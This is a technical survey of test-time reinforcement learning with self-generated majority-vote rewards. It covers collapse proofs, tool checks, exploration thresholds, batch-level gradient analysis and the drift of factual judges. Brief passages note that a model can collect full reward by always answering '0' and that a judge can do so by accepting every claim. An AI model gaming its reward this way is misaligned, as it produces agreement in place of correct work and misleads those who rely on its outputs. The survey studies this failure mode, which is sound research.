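Training on repeated answers reduced errors in all four cases, by 15% to 63%. In the biographies it also removed correct facts, as one would expect if the model learned to avoid uncertain subjects. The benefit was small for Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained on human feedback. Its share of correct facts rose from 77.4% to 79.5% in biographies and from 61.9% to 62.7% in medical answers.

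An error that the model repeats in every sample gets the highest possible score here. But Tian and colleagues took all their confidence samples from the original Llama-1, so the trained model is never used to score its own new answers.

### Majority vote as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most frequent answer as the label. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the answers, and the updated model generates the answers for the next round's vote. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, without the correct answers.

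The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

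The large gains are all in mathematics. On the science questions in GPQA, the change ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points across the six models in the main comparison.

### Two rounds of voting

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 55% of the time, the correct answer 35% of the time and other answers 10% of the time, so the wrong answer wins the vote. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. The best new policy under this penalty gives each answer its current probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the winning answer, each round multiplies that answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling.

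| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 55% | 90% | 98.5% |
| Right answer | 35% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| Other answers | 10% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Chance of at least one right answer in 16 samples | 99.9% | 73% | 17% |
| Chance that ten samples all give the wrong majority answer | 0.3% | 35% | 86% |

The last row matters most for detection. At the start, ten samples would almost always have revealed the model's uncertainty. Two rounds of training turn an inconsistent error into one that usually recurs in every sample. Semantic entropy falls from 0.93 to 0.08 if the other answers count as one group.

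Average accuracy can hide this. The same multiplication raises the probability of a right answer from 55% to 98.5% when that answer wins the vote. If the right answer wins on 70% of the questions and nearly disappears on the other 30%, where a wrong answer wins, average accuracy still rises from 49% to 69%.

The damage compounds because each round starts from the latest model. If the penalty always measured the distance from the original model, the probability of the wrong answer would stop rising at 90%.

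### The proof of collapse

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1. The proof treats each possible answer to a question as having its own adjustable number, and it assumes that the penalty for moving away from the original model is negligible. If the majority answer has probability *p* and the others have probabilities *qᵢ*, their equations for small training steps give

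d*p*/d*t* = *p*² ((1 − *p*)² + Σ *qᵢ*²).

The right-hand side stays positive until *p* reaches 1. Nothing in it depends on which answer is correct.

Drawing more samples does not help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from sampling error, where a small sample happens to favour a less probable answer. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the model is right with probability ½ − γ. The majority answer among *m* samples is then wrong with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*m*γ²). If the model is right 40% of the time, this probability is at least 72% for 64 samples and 99.4% for 256. Without outside information, nobody can generally tell such a question from one on which a large majority is right, so the training method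 Wang and colleagues propose addresses only sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a majority-vote reward eventually made its performance collapse. They also point out that a model can earn full reward on every problem by always answering "0", because its answers then all agree. In their main comparison, however, the same Qwen model scored 67.8% on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards, compared with 67.4% for GRPO with true labels. The 67.8% score may come from a point in training before the collapse.

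Their own reward depends on the reasoning as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, they measure the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. On MMLU, the solution's answer was the most probable at 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. This comparison needs at least two different answers among the samples, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

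### Tool checks for false majorities

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty across three sets of mathematics problems, so they are most common where a model has the most to learn. To avoid rewarding wrong answers, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a reward only when the majority is large, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. A strict threshold would skip the question in the example above, where the wrong answer starts at 55%, but it would still accept a wrong answer that starts at 95%.

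Liao and colleagues use evidence from outside the model's answers. A language model translates each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes.

In the 55-35-10 example, 20 samples would contain 11 with the wrong majority answer and 7 with the right one. Suppose five of the right solutions and one of the wrong ones pass the check, and each solution that passes counts as three votes instead of one. The right answer then wins by 17 votes to 13. This weighting works only if right solutions pass more often than wrong ones. A program that repeats a solution's calculations can catch an arithmetic mistake but may well reproduce a misreading of the problem.

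On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with ordinary voting and 20.8% with the checks. The other four models gained between 0.6 and 3.8 points. On MATH-500 the gains were only 1.1 to 2.2 points, mostly smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. The benefit grew with difficulty, from 0.2 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 2.0 on the hardest.

### Which kinds of exploration prevent collapse

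A tool check can only help an answer that still occurs among the samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding all but one answer from dozens of samples. Many methods therefore add exploration, a training term that keeps probability spread over several answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong this term must be.

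They analyse training on a single question. In the simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the policy towards giving all *n* answers equal probability. The outcome depends on the strength *c* of this pull:

- If *c* is below 1/*n*, training ends with one dominant answer, almost always the one that was most probable at the start.
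- If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), the policy stays spread out or becomes so again.
- In between, the outcome depends on the starting point.

With ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If one answer starts at 20% and the other nine share the rest equally, a *c* above 0.18 prevents collapse. Once the leading answer has reached 50%, the threshold rises to 0.28, so collapse is easier to prevent early. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy collapses.

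The effect of an exploration bonus, which rewards rare answers, also depends on when it is added. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If 15 of 16 samples agree, the remaining sample has an advantage of −0.94 before the division and −3.87 after it, so a bonus added after the division has to overcome a larger penalty. Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added before the division needs a coefficient above 1/ln(*G* − 1) for groups of *G* samples, or 0.37 for 16 samples. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient about two to three times as large.

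Exploration of this kind can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so a right answer in second place stays there. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 samples, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers. Exploration therefore keeps right answers available, but at some loss of accuracy until another method, such as a tool check, identifies them.

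### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

If training on one question did not affect the answers to others, accuracy could not rise above the share of questions on which the right answer won the first vote (70% in the earlier example). But test-time reinforcement learning exceeds that limit. Before training, a majority vote over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems, while after training the model's single answers were right on 83.4%.

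Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at whole batches of questions. A question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards would move the model's parameters. All questions share those parameters, and each update adds up the gradients from hundreds of questions. In the models they measured, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question and can do serious damage only if many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

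They split the majority-vote update into a part that points along the update from true labels and a part at right angles to it. Let *R* be the length of the second part divided by the length of the true-label update. Then

*R*² = ε (*s*ₑ²/*s*_g²) × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (*B* − 1)ρ_g),

where ε is the share of wrong labels and *B* the number of questions. The average alignment between the true-label gradients of two questions is ρ_g, and ρₑ is the same for the errors. The typical lengths of the gradients and errors are *s*_g and *s*ₑ. The table shows *R* for 30% wrong labels, equal lengths and a ρ_g of 0.02, which is close to one of the measured values.

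| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Aligned errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the shared signal grows in proportion to the batch size. Errors that point in the same direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch does not remove them.

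In the measurements, majority-vote errors were about as unrelated as the gradients from random rewards. Wilson and colleagues estimated the cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the expected true-label update, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Their estimates for five Qwen and Llama models ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, where values above 1 reflect estimation error. In one batch, the wrong answer won the vote on 76 questions. The majority-vote update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of these, almost entirely because of gradients from other questions.

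An experiment with deliberately wrong labels supports the explanation. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 30% by that rule reduced it to −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

The equivalence applies to single updates, but full training runs with the two kinds of label still gave different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on 256 problems per step, once with true labels and once with majority-vote labels, and tested it on MATH-500. True labels raised the accuracy of single answers by 26.2 points, and majority-vote labels raised it by 23.7. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by 9.9 points with true labels but only 2.6 with majority-vote labels. Most of the benefit of majority-vote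 training thus came from giving the existing majority answer more reliably, as in the two-round example. However, of 66 difficult test problems on which the majority had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

These results do not contradict the proof of collapse. The proof gives each question its own parameters, so questions cannot help one another, whereas the batch-level argument covers one update at a time. Over nine successive steps, the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. Wilson and colleagues expect more trouble when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, as it normally does in test-time training. Zuo and colleagues went through the 30 AIME problems 80 times and still improved accuracy greatly, so repetition does not always cause collapse within 80 passes. However,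 Qwen models also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so their gains are weaker evidence that the vote works than they seem.

### Co-Rewarding

Co-Rewarding, a 2025 method, tries to break the feedback loop by taking the labels from somewhere other than the answers being rewarded. In one version, the model answers a question and a reworded form of it, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. As with other uses of paraphrases, this helps only with errors that rewording the question corrects.

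In the other version, the votes come from a teacher, a copy of the model whose parameters slowly follow those of the model being trained. If the teacher closes 1% of the gap at each step, then ten steps after a sudden change in the trained model, it has absorbed only about 10% of that change. A temporary shift towards a wrong answer therefore barely affects the labels. But if the wrong answer already has 55% of the teacher's votes, it becomes the label despite the delay.

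A slow teacher may also have a drawback. Wilson and colleagues tested the extreme case, using labels from a frozen copy of the original model. These labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that true labels would produce.

### From mathematics to factual judges

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, with some from multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. The exception is factuality tuning, which used biographies and medical answers. Mathematics suits the method because a program can compare two final answers exactly, an interpreter can check a calculation, and mistakes on different problems usually end in different numbers. Factual answers need a test for equivalence, and checking them requires a document or database, so the method again depends on a reference.

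The errors also have to be unrelated across questions, which is the hardest condition for a truthfulness judge to meet. If a judge is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority verdict, and there are only two verdicts, every false claim that the majority accepts gets the same wrong label, "true". If the judge tends to accept confident wording, its wrong labels all reinforce that tendency. Accepting every claim would earn the full reward, as would answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect self-generated labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions.

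A judge can also cause trouble without being retrained if its scores are used to reward the model that writes the answers. The labelling rule described earlier accepted 630 of 700 right answers and 60 of 300 wrong ones. We can treat these answers as one pool and multiply the weight of every accepted answer by e².

| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 87% |
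| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 20% | 65% |
| AUROC of the judge | 0.85 | 0.67 |

As the model improves, the judge becomes worse at detecting its errors, even though the judge is unchanged. Training has removed most of the errors that the judge could detect, so the judge accepts most of those that remain. An AUROC measured before training therefore doesn't show how well the judge works afterwards.

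Retraining the judge on the model's new answers would not solve this if the labels come from agreement. In the two-round example, all ten samples end up giving the wrong answer 86% of the time, so a new judge would usually learn that it is true. A fixed judge trained on the original model's samples would have learned from their disagreement, and it can still apply what it learned if it reads only text. A fixed probe may fail because training the model also changes the activations the probe reads.

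*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists such drift in the feedback among the main risks of training with less human input. It recommends evaluating the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability. For a factual judge, that means checking a fresh sample of the trained model's answers against known facts after each round, because the agreement rate will rise whether the model is settling on true answers or false ones.
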